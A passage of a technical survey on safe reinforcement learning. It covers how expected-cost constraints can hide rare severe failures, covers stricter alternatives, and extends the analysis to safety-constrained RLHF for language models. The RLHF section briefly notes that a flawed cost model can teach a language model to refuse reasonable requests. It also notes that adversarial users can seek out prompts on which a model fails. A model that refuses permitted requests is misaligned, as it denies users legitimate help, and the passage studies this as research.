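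| SAC-PID | 2,520.7 / 3.0 | 1,608.2 / 17.1 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 33.2 / 22.0 |
| CVPO | 1,988.1 / 19.2 | 2,144.4 / 14.8 | 26.8 / 24.9 | 32.4 / 25.1 |
| CPO | 1,802.2 / 30.4 | 1,520.3 / 44.9 | 7.1 / 19.4 | 12.0 / 31.1 |
| SAC-SGPC | 2,658.0 / 0.0 | 2,831.3 / 1.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 29.4 / 14.4 |
| TD3-SGPC | 1,997.6 / 15.6 | 2,850.7 / 11.7 | 23.3 / 9.6 | 33.8 / 8.8 |

Both new methods stay under the limit on all four tasks and earn the most reward on Walker2d. CPO's low rewards on the navigation tasks are partly due to the short training run of 3 million steps. CPO cannot reuse old data, and Liu and colleagues note that it may need more experience to converge.

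The improvement is less clear on PointGoal1, where CVPO gets slightly more reward than SAC-SGPC and stays just within the limit, while SAC-SGPC uses only about half of the allowed cost. With a limit of 5 on the same task, SAC-SGPC has a cost of 1.8 and a reward of 18.7, compared with 4.1 and 22.7 for TD3 with an ordinary multiplier. But on the one-legged Hopper robot with the same limit, this version of TD3 has an average cost of 390, while SAC-SGPC has a cost of zero and a higher reward.

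The method's design may explain some of the unused allowance. Liu and colleagues proved that adding their constraint preserves the original optimum if that optimum also satisfies the new constraint, but the optimum in the two-route example may not satisfy it. The fast route has an expected cost of 0.2, which exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the method can make the robot avoid that route every time. The robot would then earn 6 instead of 7.

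In 2026, Zhou and colleagues studied guarantees for primal-dual learning when the agent must also discover a compact description of how the environment works. They distinguish two ways of adding up violations over $K$ rounds of learning. *Soft violation* lets rounds below the limit cancel out rounds above it, while *hard violation* counts only the excesses. If the robot takes the fast route on every fourth trip and the slow route otherwise, its soft violation is zero, but its hard violation grows by 0.15 with each fast trip and reaches 37.5 over 1,000 trips.

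For the policies that their main algorithm outputs, soft violation and lost reward each grow roughly as $\sqrt{K}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, each totals 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. When exploratory actions are counted too, the growth rate worsens to $K^{3/4}$, or 0.1 per round over the same 10,000 rounds. A second algorithm limits hard violation to about $\sqrt{K}$ for its output policies but loses more reward. Zhou and colleagues state that none of these results implies safety in each episode during learning.

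In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtain a guarantee for each training episode. Their agent learns a model of the environment and estimates the model's uncertainty. It samples a set of plausible environments from this model and accepts only policies that meet a tightened cost limit in all of them. As the agent collects data, the sampled environments become more alike and it can try more rewarding policies.

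With high probability, every policy the agent runs will then have an expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes that the true dynamics differ from a prior model by at most a known amount, and that the agent starts with a policy that is safe by some margin in every environment consistent with that model. The proof can require very many sampled environments, although far fewer sufficed in the experiments, which included a real robot. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so an individual episode can still exceed the limit.

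## How an average can hide rare failures

The methods described so far limit expected cumulative cost. This quantity is an average over episodes that usually discounts later steps and adds up costs regardless of their order. A learning agent also has to estimate it from a sample that may contain no failures. Each of these can hide a rare failure, and defenders of the expected-cost limit have a reply to each.

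### Averaging over episodes

Suppose one policy has a cost of 10 in every episode, and another has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and no cost in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 10, so a limit of 10 allows both. A Lagrangian method does not distinguish between them either, because its multiplier responds only to the gap between the mean cost and the limit (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*).

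*BCPPO* (2026) points out that a policy with no cost in 95 percent of episodes and a cost of $L$ in the rest is feasible whenever $0.05L$ is within the limit. Under Safety Gym's limit of 25, $L$ can be as high as 500, so the robot can spend half its time doing something unsafe in one episode out of twenty. *SteinGate* (2026) calls this weakness "expectation myopia".

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show how far the damage in an episode can be from its mean. The agent starts in a state with two actions. Going left earns a reward of 1, does one unit of damage and leads back to the same state. Going right ends the episode. If the limit on expected damage is $c$, the best policy that uses the same probabilities at every step goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$, which makes the expected damage exactly $c$.

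With a limit of 5, the agent goes left with probability 5/6. To do at least $k$ units of damage it has to go left $k$ times in a row, so

$$P(\text{damage} \ge k) = \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^k$$

About 17 percent of episodes have no damage, and 33 percent have more than the limit of 5 units. Damage reaches 20 units, four times the limit, in 2.6 percent of episodes, and 50 units in about one episode in 9,100.

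Another policy has the same expected return and expected damage but no bad episodes. It goes left exactly five times and then right, so the agent has to count. The argument that a constrained agent needs no memory removes this counting by converting the policy's occupation measure into a stationary policy. Because the counting policy goes left five times for every time it goes right, the stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6. The two policies are equivalent in the CMDP. Castellano and colleagues recover the better policy by adding the remaining damage allowance to the state and requiring the agent to stay within it with probability one.

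Whether the difference matters depends on who bears the damage. Over 10,000 episodes, the counting policy causes 50,000 units of damage, and the random policy's total is typically within about 1 percent of that. A company that insures a whole fleet can therefore treat the two policies as equal. But the random policy causes 20 or more units of damage in roughly 260 of those episodes, and a bystander in one of them has no reason to see the policies as equal.

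Tetteh and Fleming measured the gap by training standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, running each final policy for 100 episodes, and comparing the mean cost of all the episodes with that of the ten worst. The table gives their results for PointGoal1, and for one algorithm on PointPush1, under a cost limit of 25. TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to standard policy-training algorithms, and FOCOPS is another method that limits expected cost.

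| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

CPO meets the cost limit on average, but its worst episodes have costs more than five times the limit. These episodes contribute 13.9 of its mean cost of 19. For SAC-Lag on PointPush1, the worst tenth of episodes accounts for about 95 percent of all cost, even though the mean of 8 looks very safe.

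However, the first four policies in the table also exceed the limit on average, so anyone who looked only at mean cost would have rejected them. On the navigation tasks, the policies that met the limit on average but had bad worst episodes earned almost no reward, so nobody would deploy them. A capable policy with an acceptable mean cost and terrible worst episodes would be more worrying, but these measurements do not include one. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, CVPO and the SGPC methods met the limit on PointGoal1 with high reward, but their average costs do not show how bad their worst episodes were.

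### What defenders can say about severe episodes

If all bad episodes are equally bad, as when each failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the average cost doesn't hide differences in severity. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) treats a limit on this average, without discounting, as a chance constraint, which limits the probability of an unsafe outcome. If the episode continues and failures can repeat, the limit is still an upper bound on the probability of failure, because the expected number of failures is never smaller than the probability of at least one.

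But the failure probability is itself an average over starting states. Suppose a warehouse robot starts 5 percent of its episodes at a cramped loading bay and hits something in every one of them, but never hits anything in its other episodes. Its overall failure probability is 0.05, so it meets a limit of 0.05 even though people at the loading bay see a failure every time it starts there.

When episodes differ in severity, Markov's inequality gives some protection. If costs are never negative,

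$$P(\text{total cost} \ge a) \le \frac{J_C(\pi)}{a}$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is undiscounted. With Safety Gym's limit of 25, at most 10 percent of episodes can have a cost of 250 or more, and at most 2.5 percent can reach 1,000. So a limit on the mean does restrict the tail, and a designer can make severe episodes as rare as desired by lowering the limit.

This can greatly reduce reward. Suppose a designer wants at most one episode in a thousand to reach 20 units of damage in the left-or-right example. Markov's inequality guarantees this only if the limit is no higher than 0.02, which reduces the expected return from 5 to 0.02. A designer who knew the exact distribution could set the limit at about 2.4. The counting policy has no such episodes and keeps the full return of 5. The inequality's bound must hold for every possible distribution, so it is usually far above the true probability for any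 particular one.

Tetteh and Fleming tested how well a lower limit on mean cost works. They trained SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag with cost limits of 25, 10 and 5, and counted a policy as safe if its ten worst episodes out of 100 had an average cost of at most 25. On the running robot HalfCheetah, SAC-Lag with a limit of 10 and a method that penalizes predicted tail cost both had no cost in their worst episodes, but SAC-Lag had a return of 1,693 and the tail-penalty method had a return of 2,868. None of the three limits made PPO-Lag safe on HalfCheetah. On the one-legged Hopper, both algorithms produced a safe policy with a limit of 5, and each had a higher return than the tail-penalty method. These results show that a lower limit on the mean can be enough, but they give little idea of how often, because each setting had only one training run.

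Defenders can also reply that the cost function is at fault. If one event is a thousand times as bad as another, its cost should be a thousand times as high. If scraping a shelf has a cost of 1, hitting a person has a cost of 1,000 and the limit is 0.5, the robot can hit someone in at most one episode out of 2,000. On this view, a cost of 1,000 once in a hundred episodes is as bad as a cost of 10 in every episode, and if that seems wrong, the designer chose the wrong numbers.

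*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may still choose to collide if the reward's penalty for a collision has the wrong scale. A designer can make the same mistake when setting the cost of a collision in a constraint. If one cost function covers both scrapes and injuries, the designer has to decide in advance how many scrapes equal one injury. Setting a separate limit for each type of harm avoids that decision.

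Separate limits do not help when severity depends on the total. In the left-or-right example, each unit of damage is identical, and an episode with 20 units is bad only because they add up. The designer would have to include the running total in the state and penalize each further unit more heavily.

In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) write that constraints on expected values suit the mathematics of learning from samples but are typically insufficient for most engineering systems. Their formulation requires the system to stay within its permitted states with high probability at every time step. For a reactor, that could mean keeping the temperature below a critical value.

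### Discounting late failures

At a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 500 has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, so about 150 such failures weigh as much as one at the start. A limit of 0.05 on the discounted sum of failures allows a policy that fails once in every episode, as long as the failure comes at step 299 or later. An agent can therefore satisfy the constraint by delaying a failure instead of avoiding it.

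*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) notes that discounting risk makes error states in the near future count more, but recommends it to prevent the learning algorithm from oscillating. In a finite MDP, the algorithm is certain to converge to an optimal policy if risk and reward have the same discount factor and a fixed relative weight. The paper also offers a compromise in which the agent learns with discounted risk, but undiscounted risk is the criterion for when to stop adjusting the weight.

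Current practice often has a similar split but lacks the safeguard. The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested train their value functions on discounted costs, while the evaluation sums undiscounted costs. This mismatch may cause some of the excess cost in their results.

Discounting is correct when it models something real, such as a constant chance that the task ends for outside reasons. If that chance is 1 percent per step, only 0.66 percent of episodes reach step 500, and the discounted cost is the true expected cost. A robot with a fixed shift of 1,000 steps doesn't have this chance of ending early, so its designer can drop the discount or raise the factor from 0.99 to 0.9999, which gives a failure at step 500 a weight of 0.95. However, errors then build up over a longer horizon. In the bound by Paternain and colleagues on the duality gap for neural networks, the multiplier on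 the mismatch rises from 100 to 10,000. The factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in CPO's bound on violations rises from 10,000 to 100 million. These are worst-case bounds, but they explain why people still use discounting even where nobody thinks late failures matter less.

### Scattered and consecutive violations

An undiscounted sum of costs is the same in any order. Eight unsafe steps spread over an episode add up to the same cost as eight in a row, although a motor that may survive overheating for eight separate seconds may burn out if it overheats for eight seconds continuously. Limiting cumulative cost also leaves the maximum cost along the way uncontrolled, as *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. For example, exceeding a force limit by 1 newton for a hundred steps can cost the same as exceeding it by 100 newtons for one step.

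*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure of prolonged violations called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). The paper illustrates it with two paths that have similar total costs. On one, the agent spends up to eight consecutive steps in an unsafe area, while on the other it crosses the boundary several times but never stays for more than three steps. The paper argues that the second path does less harm and that the agent learns more from it about where the boundary lies.

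For each episode, EMCC divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. It then takes the highest value from each batch of episodes and averages these values over all batches in a given part of training. In their experiments, Eckel and colleagues average only the highest tenth of these values, so that the measure reflects the most prolonged violations.

They tested five algorithms on Circle2D, a simple task they designed, with episodes of at most 50 steps. The agent earns more reward the closer it gets to a point inside a circular unsafe region, so the best safe policy is to wait at the edge of the region. The table shows results for the hardest level, where the cost limit is 5. SAC-LB replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a barrier function, a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

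| Algorithm | EMCC, first third of training | EMCC, last third | Mean cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.42 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.47 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.59 | 0.47 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The final policies of SAC-LB and WCSAC have almost no mean cost, but late in training their worst episodes still include an unbroken violation that lasts at least half the episode. The final mean cost does not reveal these violations.

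EMCC can also hide unsafe behavior. TRPO-Lag has the best score in the last third of training, but its final policy exceeds the limit. According to Eckel and colleagues, the agent ignores the unsafe region and moves straight through it. A crossing takes about nine of 50 steps, so EMCC is low even if the agent crosses the region in every episode. The measure is useful alongside the total cost but cannot replace it.

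Long violations also seem to explain some of the bad episodes in Safety-Gymnasium. Tetteh and Fleming plotted the cumulative cost of 40 episodes for one policy per task. In the navigation episodes with the highest cost, the cost built up over a large part of the episode rather than coming from one crash.

A designer can account for timing within a CMDP by adding the duration of the current violation to the state. If the cost is 1 for the first unsafe step in a row, 2 for the second and so on, eight isolated unsafe steps have a total cost of 8, while eight consecutive ones have a total cost of 36. But the designer has to know beforehand that duration matters and how fast the harm grows. Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe step, so the total would be 8 in both cases.

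### Failures that are missing from the data

So far the expected cost has been known. In practice the agent estimates it from the episodes it has run, which may not include a rare failure. If a policy fails with probability 1 in 10,000 in any given episode, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $0.9999^n$.

| Episodes | Probability of seeing no failure | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
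| 100 | 99% | One evaluation by Tetteh and Fleming |
| 1,000 | 90% | Training for 1 million steps, at 1,000 steps per episode |
| 10,000 | 37% | Training for 10 million steps, as in Safety Gym |
| 30,000 | 5% | |

The training results are less informative than they appear in the table because the agent keeps changing its policy, so the episodes come from many policies.

Suppose this failure has a cost of 1,000 and the limit is 0.05. The true expected cost is 0.1, twice the limit. With batches of 100 episodes, 99 percent of batches contain no failure, so the estimated cost is zero and the Lagrange multiplier falls. A batch with one failure gives an estimate of 10, which is 200 times the limit. The agent would need about a million episodes with an unchanged policy to get an estimate that is typically within 10 percent of the true value. Assigning larger costs to severe events makes the expected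 cost reflect their severity, but it also makes the expected cost harder to estimate.

The estimates for individual actions have the same problem. *BCPPO* notes that rare events leave some of these estimates with little data, so it trains several cost critics on different random samples and adds a penalty where they disagree. It keeps the limit on mean cost and does not treat the disagreement as a probability of disaster. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replays rare, costly experiences more often so that they affect learning more, and reports a lower probability of constraint violations than methods based on expected cost. Both techniques get more out of the data, but replay only works for events that have already happened.

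Defenders of averages can fairly say that this problem is not unique to averages, because any other measure of rare failure also needs data on rare failures, and often more of it. *SteinGate*, which criticises expected-cost limits, also acknowledges that direct estimates of the tail vary so much during learning that the agent can swing between excessive caution and catastrophic failure.

If a fixed policy runs for $n$ episodes without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure probability is below about $3/n$. For 10,000 episodes, that bound is 0.0003. This is enough for a designer who can accept three failures in 10,000 episodes, but it can't show that the rate is as low as one in a million.

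### Average harmfulness in language models

Researchers have extended the same argument from robots to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. In CMDP terms, the prompt is the starting state and the response is the episode. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a cost to this process. Human annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. A positive cost means the response is harmful, and a negative cost means it is harmless.

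Dai and colleagues first write down the constraint they want, which is a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt:

$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for all prompts } x \text{ and responses } y$$

They then explain that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, and replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[C(x,y)\right] + d \le 0$$

The constant margin $d$ gives the designer some control over how often harmful responses occur. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training.

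Costs in Safety Gym are never negative, so a safe episode cannot reduce the total. When a language model is trained with human feedback, a very harmless response can have a large negative cost, which offsets the cost of a harmful response. Markov's inequality then no longer applies, because it requires costs that are never negative. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this offsetting "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though half its responses are harmful.

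Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with its positive part and requires the average to be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\right] = 0$$

Harmless responses now count as zero, so they cannot offset harmful ones. In the two-prompt example the average is 2.5, which violates the constraint. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* describes the same method for turning an average-cost limit into a limit on every step. This is still a constraint on an expected cost, so defenders of the CMDP can argue that the remedy fits within their framework. But the zero-duality-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not apply, because it requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and non-negative costs cannot average below zero. RePO therefore uses a penalty weight that only rises, up to a cap. It optimises only helpfulness for safe responses, and adds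 the penalty for unsafe ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, the model that Dai and colleagues had used. In one experiment, the average cost was below zero from the start, although nearly half of the responses were unsafe. Training with the ordinary limit did not improve safety further. Late in training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with a few for RePO.

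The finished models differ less. The table shows the results after training Alpaca-7B, with the share of safe responses according to the cost model and GPT-4. The GPT-4 evaluation used a partly different set of prompts. SACPO is another method that limits average harmfulness.

| Model | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
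| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

The Safe RLHF model has an average cost far below zero, but the cost model still rates more than 9 percent of its responses as harmful. RePO does better on both measures and scores higher on helpfulness. The GPT-4 column deserves more weight because the cost model also supplied the training signal. By GPT-4's ratings, RePO is still far from making every response safe.

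In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) defend constraining the average cost. They argue that enforcing safety on every sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, making optimisation "brittle" because the single worst violation would determine the result. Their method, CS-RLHF, penalises average cost above a threshold, using a fixed weight. They prove that the average exceeds the threshold by at most $\epsilon$ if this weight is at least the maximum reward divided by $\epsilon$. With a maximum reward of 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 this way would take a weight of at least 1,000. In practice they use a moderate weight.

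The objection about brittleness holds for a true worst-case constraint, which RePO does not impose in practice. RePO penalises the average excess cost over a batch, so one terrible response affects the result only in proportion to its cost. The main difference from CS-RLHF is that RePO cuts off negative values for each response before averaging, whereas CS-RLHF does so after averaging, when low-cost responses have already offset high-cost ones. The cost scores in CS-RLHF lie between 0 and 1, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, nine responses with a score of 0.05 and one with a score of 0.95 have an acceptable average of 0.14. Pandit and colleagues themselves call safety guarantees for each instance essential against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

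Their criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model contains a better argument for averaging, although they do not use it for that purpose. The model rated a harmless reply about lock picking as unsafe, with a score of 0.80, apparently because of the words in it. If the cost model makes such mistakes, a rule that allows no violations also penalizes harmless responses, and the language model may learn to refuse reasonable requests. A limit on the average cost leaves room for some false alarms, but real harm can fill that room just as easily.

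Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the estimation problem. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some of the prompts and trains a candidate model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit. It then tests the candidate on the unused prompts by computing an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

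$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the test, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $m$ is the number of test prompts and $t$ depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. If the sample average has a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples, the probability of returning a model that violates the limit is at most a value the designer chooses.

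In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the limit. In a separate comparison with one trial per setting, it met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's responses as more harmless on 46 percent of prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29 percent.

The guarantee still concerns the average. Suppose half of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5, as in the example from Peng and colleagues. With 4,000 test prompts and 90 percent confidence, the upper bound is

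$$-2.5 + 1.28 \times \frac{7.5}{\sqrt{4000}} \approx -2.35$$

so the model passes easily, although half of its responses are harmful. More test data would only make the algorithm more confident in the same average. RAD, a 2026 method that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists among the successors of Safe RLHF, constrains the distribution of costs instead.

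Chittepu and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and deployment. Harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and users may rephrase a request to avoid detection. A user who wants harmful output can look for prompts on which the model fails and send only those, whereas a robot does not choose its starting state in order to fail. The average over other users' prompts offers no protection against such a user.

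## The case for a stricter constraint

A designer worried about rare failures can keep the constrained problem but limit something other than the average. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. On this view, the average is the wrong criterion, and a better algorithm for meeting it will not help. Proposed replacements range from a cap on the probability of failure to an outright ban on failure. Stricter criteria are harder to train for, and some can leave the agent with no permitted action.

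### State, chance, instantaneous and almost-sure constraints

The survey by Wachi and colleagues treats each proposal as a different condition on the same problem of maximising expected return. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, and let $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A *state constraint* limits the expected discounted number of steps in unsafe states:

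$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t \in U)\right] \le \beta$$

This is the ordinary expected-cost constraint with a cost of 1 in every unsafe state, so it is no stricter than the limit in Safety Gym.

A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step:

$$P_\pi\left(s_t \in U \text{ for at least one } t \le H\right) \le \delta$$

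The constraint is "joint" because it covers all the steps of an episode together. A violation counts the same no matter when it happens or how long it lasts.

An *instantaneous constraint* gives every step its own limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[C(s_t)\right] \le \beta_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

Quiet steps can no longer offset dangerous ones, but safe episodes still can offset dangerous episodes.

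An *almost-sure constraint* must hold with probability one. It can apply to the total cost of an episode or to each step:

$$P_\pi\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t C(s_t) \le \beta\right) = 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad P_\pi\left(C(s_t) \le \beta_t\right) = 1 \text{ for every } t$$

Suppose a robot runs episodes of 1,000 steps. In one episode out of a hundred it gets caught in a hazard at a random time and stays there for 50 steps. Without discounting, the constraints apply to very different numbers:

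| Constraint | Quantity it limits | Value for this robot |
|---|---|---|
| State | Expected number of unsafe steps | 0.5 |
| Joint chance | Probability of any unsafe step | 0.01 |
| Instantaneous | Probability of being unsafe at a typical step | 0.0005 |
| Almost-sure, on the total | Unsafe steps in the worst episode | 50 |

With a limit of 25 unsafe steps, the robot passes easily on average but fails the almost-sure version.

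Some of these constraints are special cases of others. Wachi and Shen's survey shows that a limit on total expected cost is equivalent to a series of instantaneous limits, each equal to the expected allowance remaining at that step under the policy. Those limits depend on the policy, so a designer could not set them in advance. The same conversion works for almost-sure limits, where the remaining allowance is a number the agent can track during the episode.

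Wachi and colleagues also note that algorithms for limits on the total cost usually aim for safety once training has converged, while algorithms for almost-sure limits on each step usually try to guarantee safety during training too. The almost-sure algorithms are generally safer but earn less reward.

### From expected visits to the probability of any visit

A joint chance constraint is hard to optimise directly, because "at least one failure" is not a sum over steps and the usual learning methods rely on sums. Most algorithms therefore replace it with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The justification is Boole's inequality: the probability that $A$ or $B$ happens is at most $P(A) + P(B)$, since the sum counts the cases where both happen twice. Applied to the steps of an episode, this gives

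$$P_\pi\left(\text{any } s_t \in U\right) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H} P_\pi(s_t \in U) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbf{1}(s_t \in U)\right]$$

The equality holds because the probability of an event is the average of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.02, the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most 0.02.

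The two sides are equal only when no episode has more than one unsafe step. The robot in the example has 0.5 expected unsafe steps but a failure probability of 0.01. A designer who accepts failures in 2 percent of episodes should accept this robot, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 25 times a limit of 0.02. If its violations still lasted 50 steps each, it would meet that limit only if it failed in at most one episode in 2,500. The substitute constraint is therefore safe but 50 times stricter than the designer intended. Ending each episode at the first failure removes the discrepancy, if the task allows it.

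### Why an almost-sure limit needs memory

Under an expected-cost constraint, a policy that uses past costs has no advantage over one that uses only the current state. Castellano and colleagues prove that it can have an advantage under an almost-sure constraint. In their left-or-right example with a limit of 5 units, a policy that always goes left with the same probability $p$ has a probability of at least $p^6$ of going left six times in a row. Even at $p = 0.1$, where this probability is one in a million, the policy violates the constraint because any positive probability of exceeding the limit is a violation. The only memoryless policy that satisfies the constraint never goes left and gets no reward, while a policy that counts its left moves can get a reward of 5.

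The agent does not need to remember the whole episode, however. It only needs the damage budget that it has left, which starts at the limit $\Delta$ and falls by one whenever damage occurs:

$$K_0 = \Delta, \qquad K_{t+1} = K_t - D_{t+1}$$

where $D_{t+1}$ is 1 if the latest step caused damage and 0 otherwise. If the state includes $K_t$, a policy that looks only at this enlarged state can earn as much as any policy with full memory. The price is a larger problem. A warehouse with 1,000 states and a budget of 5 becomes a problem with 6,000 states, one copy of the warehouse for each budget from 0 to 5.

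The agent also needs to know which actions it can still afford. Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$ as the smallest budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of never overspending. It satisfies

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' :\, T(s,a,s')>0} \left[\, d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \,\right]$$

where $d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if that move can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The maximum assumes the worst possible outcome of the action, and the minimum assumes that the agent then acts as carefully as it can. To compute the budgets, start with zero everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly until nothing changes.

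For example, suppose a robot can take a slow, clear route or a fast route through a narrow aisle. It may scrape a shelf on the way into the aisle, and every way out may cause another scrape. The first round of the calculation gives a minimal budget of 1 for entering the aisle and 1 for leaving it. The second round adds the two, so the fast route needs a budget of 2 and the slow route needs none. A robot with one unit of budget left must therefore take the slow route.

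It must do so even if each scrape has a probability of one in a million, because the formula uses only whether a move is possible, not how likely it is. The agent therefore has to see each possible outcome only once, which takes far less data than estimating its probability. But the rarest outcome determines how much data the agent needs. With 100 states, 5 actions and 95 percent confidence, the paper's bound is about 1,450 trials of every action in every state if each possible outcome has a probability of at least 1 in 100, and about 145,000 if the rarest has a probability of 1 in 10,000. An agent that has never seen a rare kind of damage will compute a budget that is too low.

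### Sauté RL

Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") applies the same idea to neural networks and continuous costs. The agent receives its remaining budget $z_t$ as an extra input, which it updates by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - C(s_t)}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = \beta$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. The division adjusts for the lower weight of later costs. With a budget of 10 and a factor of 0.9, a cost of 1 at the first step leaves an allowance of 9, which is enough to pay for a cost of 10 one step later. In their experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the factor to 1, so the budget simply counts down.

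The agent gets its normal reward as long as the remaining budget $z_t$ is not negative. Once the budget runs out, it gets a large penalty $n$ at every step instead. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with no multiplier to tune. The change affects only the environment, so it can be used with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. The designer can also change the budget after training. A single policy trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 worked for test budgets of 40, 60 and 80.

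The guarantee of safety with probability one holds only for an infinite penalty. Sootla and colleagues prove that the solutions' values approach those of the infinite case as $n$ grows, but in practice $n$ must be finite, and the agent can then weigh the average penalty against the average reward. Suppose $n$ is 200 and the budget runs out 100 steps before the end in one episode out of a million. The expected penalty is then 0.02, so the agent will accept the risk for any larger gain in expected reward. Raising $n$ does not fully solve the problem. On a double pendulum task, increasing it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but some episodes exceeded the limit again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large penalties made training unstable.

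The approach worked well on simple tasks. On the pendulum swing-up task, the Sauté versions of three standard algorithms kept every episode within budget across five training runs, each tested for 100 episodes, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded the limit in some episodes. Averages can hide unsafe behaviour even when nothing random happens during an episode. On the double pendulum, CPO and a Lagrangian method learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and the mean was still acceptable.

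On Safety Gym tasks, a few Sauté episodes still exceeded the limit. The paper lists other drawbacks: each additional constraint adds another input, the agent can still violate the limit while learning, and forbidding any violation can be too restrictive for some applications.

### When no action is safe

An almost-sure limit may also be impossible to meet. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent whose limit for the current step is 0.1 when every available action has a cost of 0.5, so any action breaks the constraint. The agent's mistake was entering that state, but an agent that is still learning may not have known where the state would lead.

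The MASE algorithm avoids this situation with an emergency stop. For each action, the agent estimates the cost and a margin of error, and takes the action only if their sum is within the limit. With a limit of 0.1, an action with a cost of 0.06 ± 0.02 is allowed, but one with 0.06 ± 0.05 is not. If no action meets this condition, the agent stops, returns to its starting state and receives a penalty for the move that led to the stop. The penalty is smaller when the margin of error is large, since the stop may then have been unnecessary.

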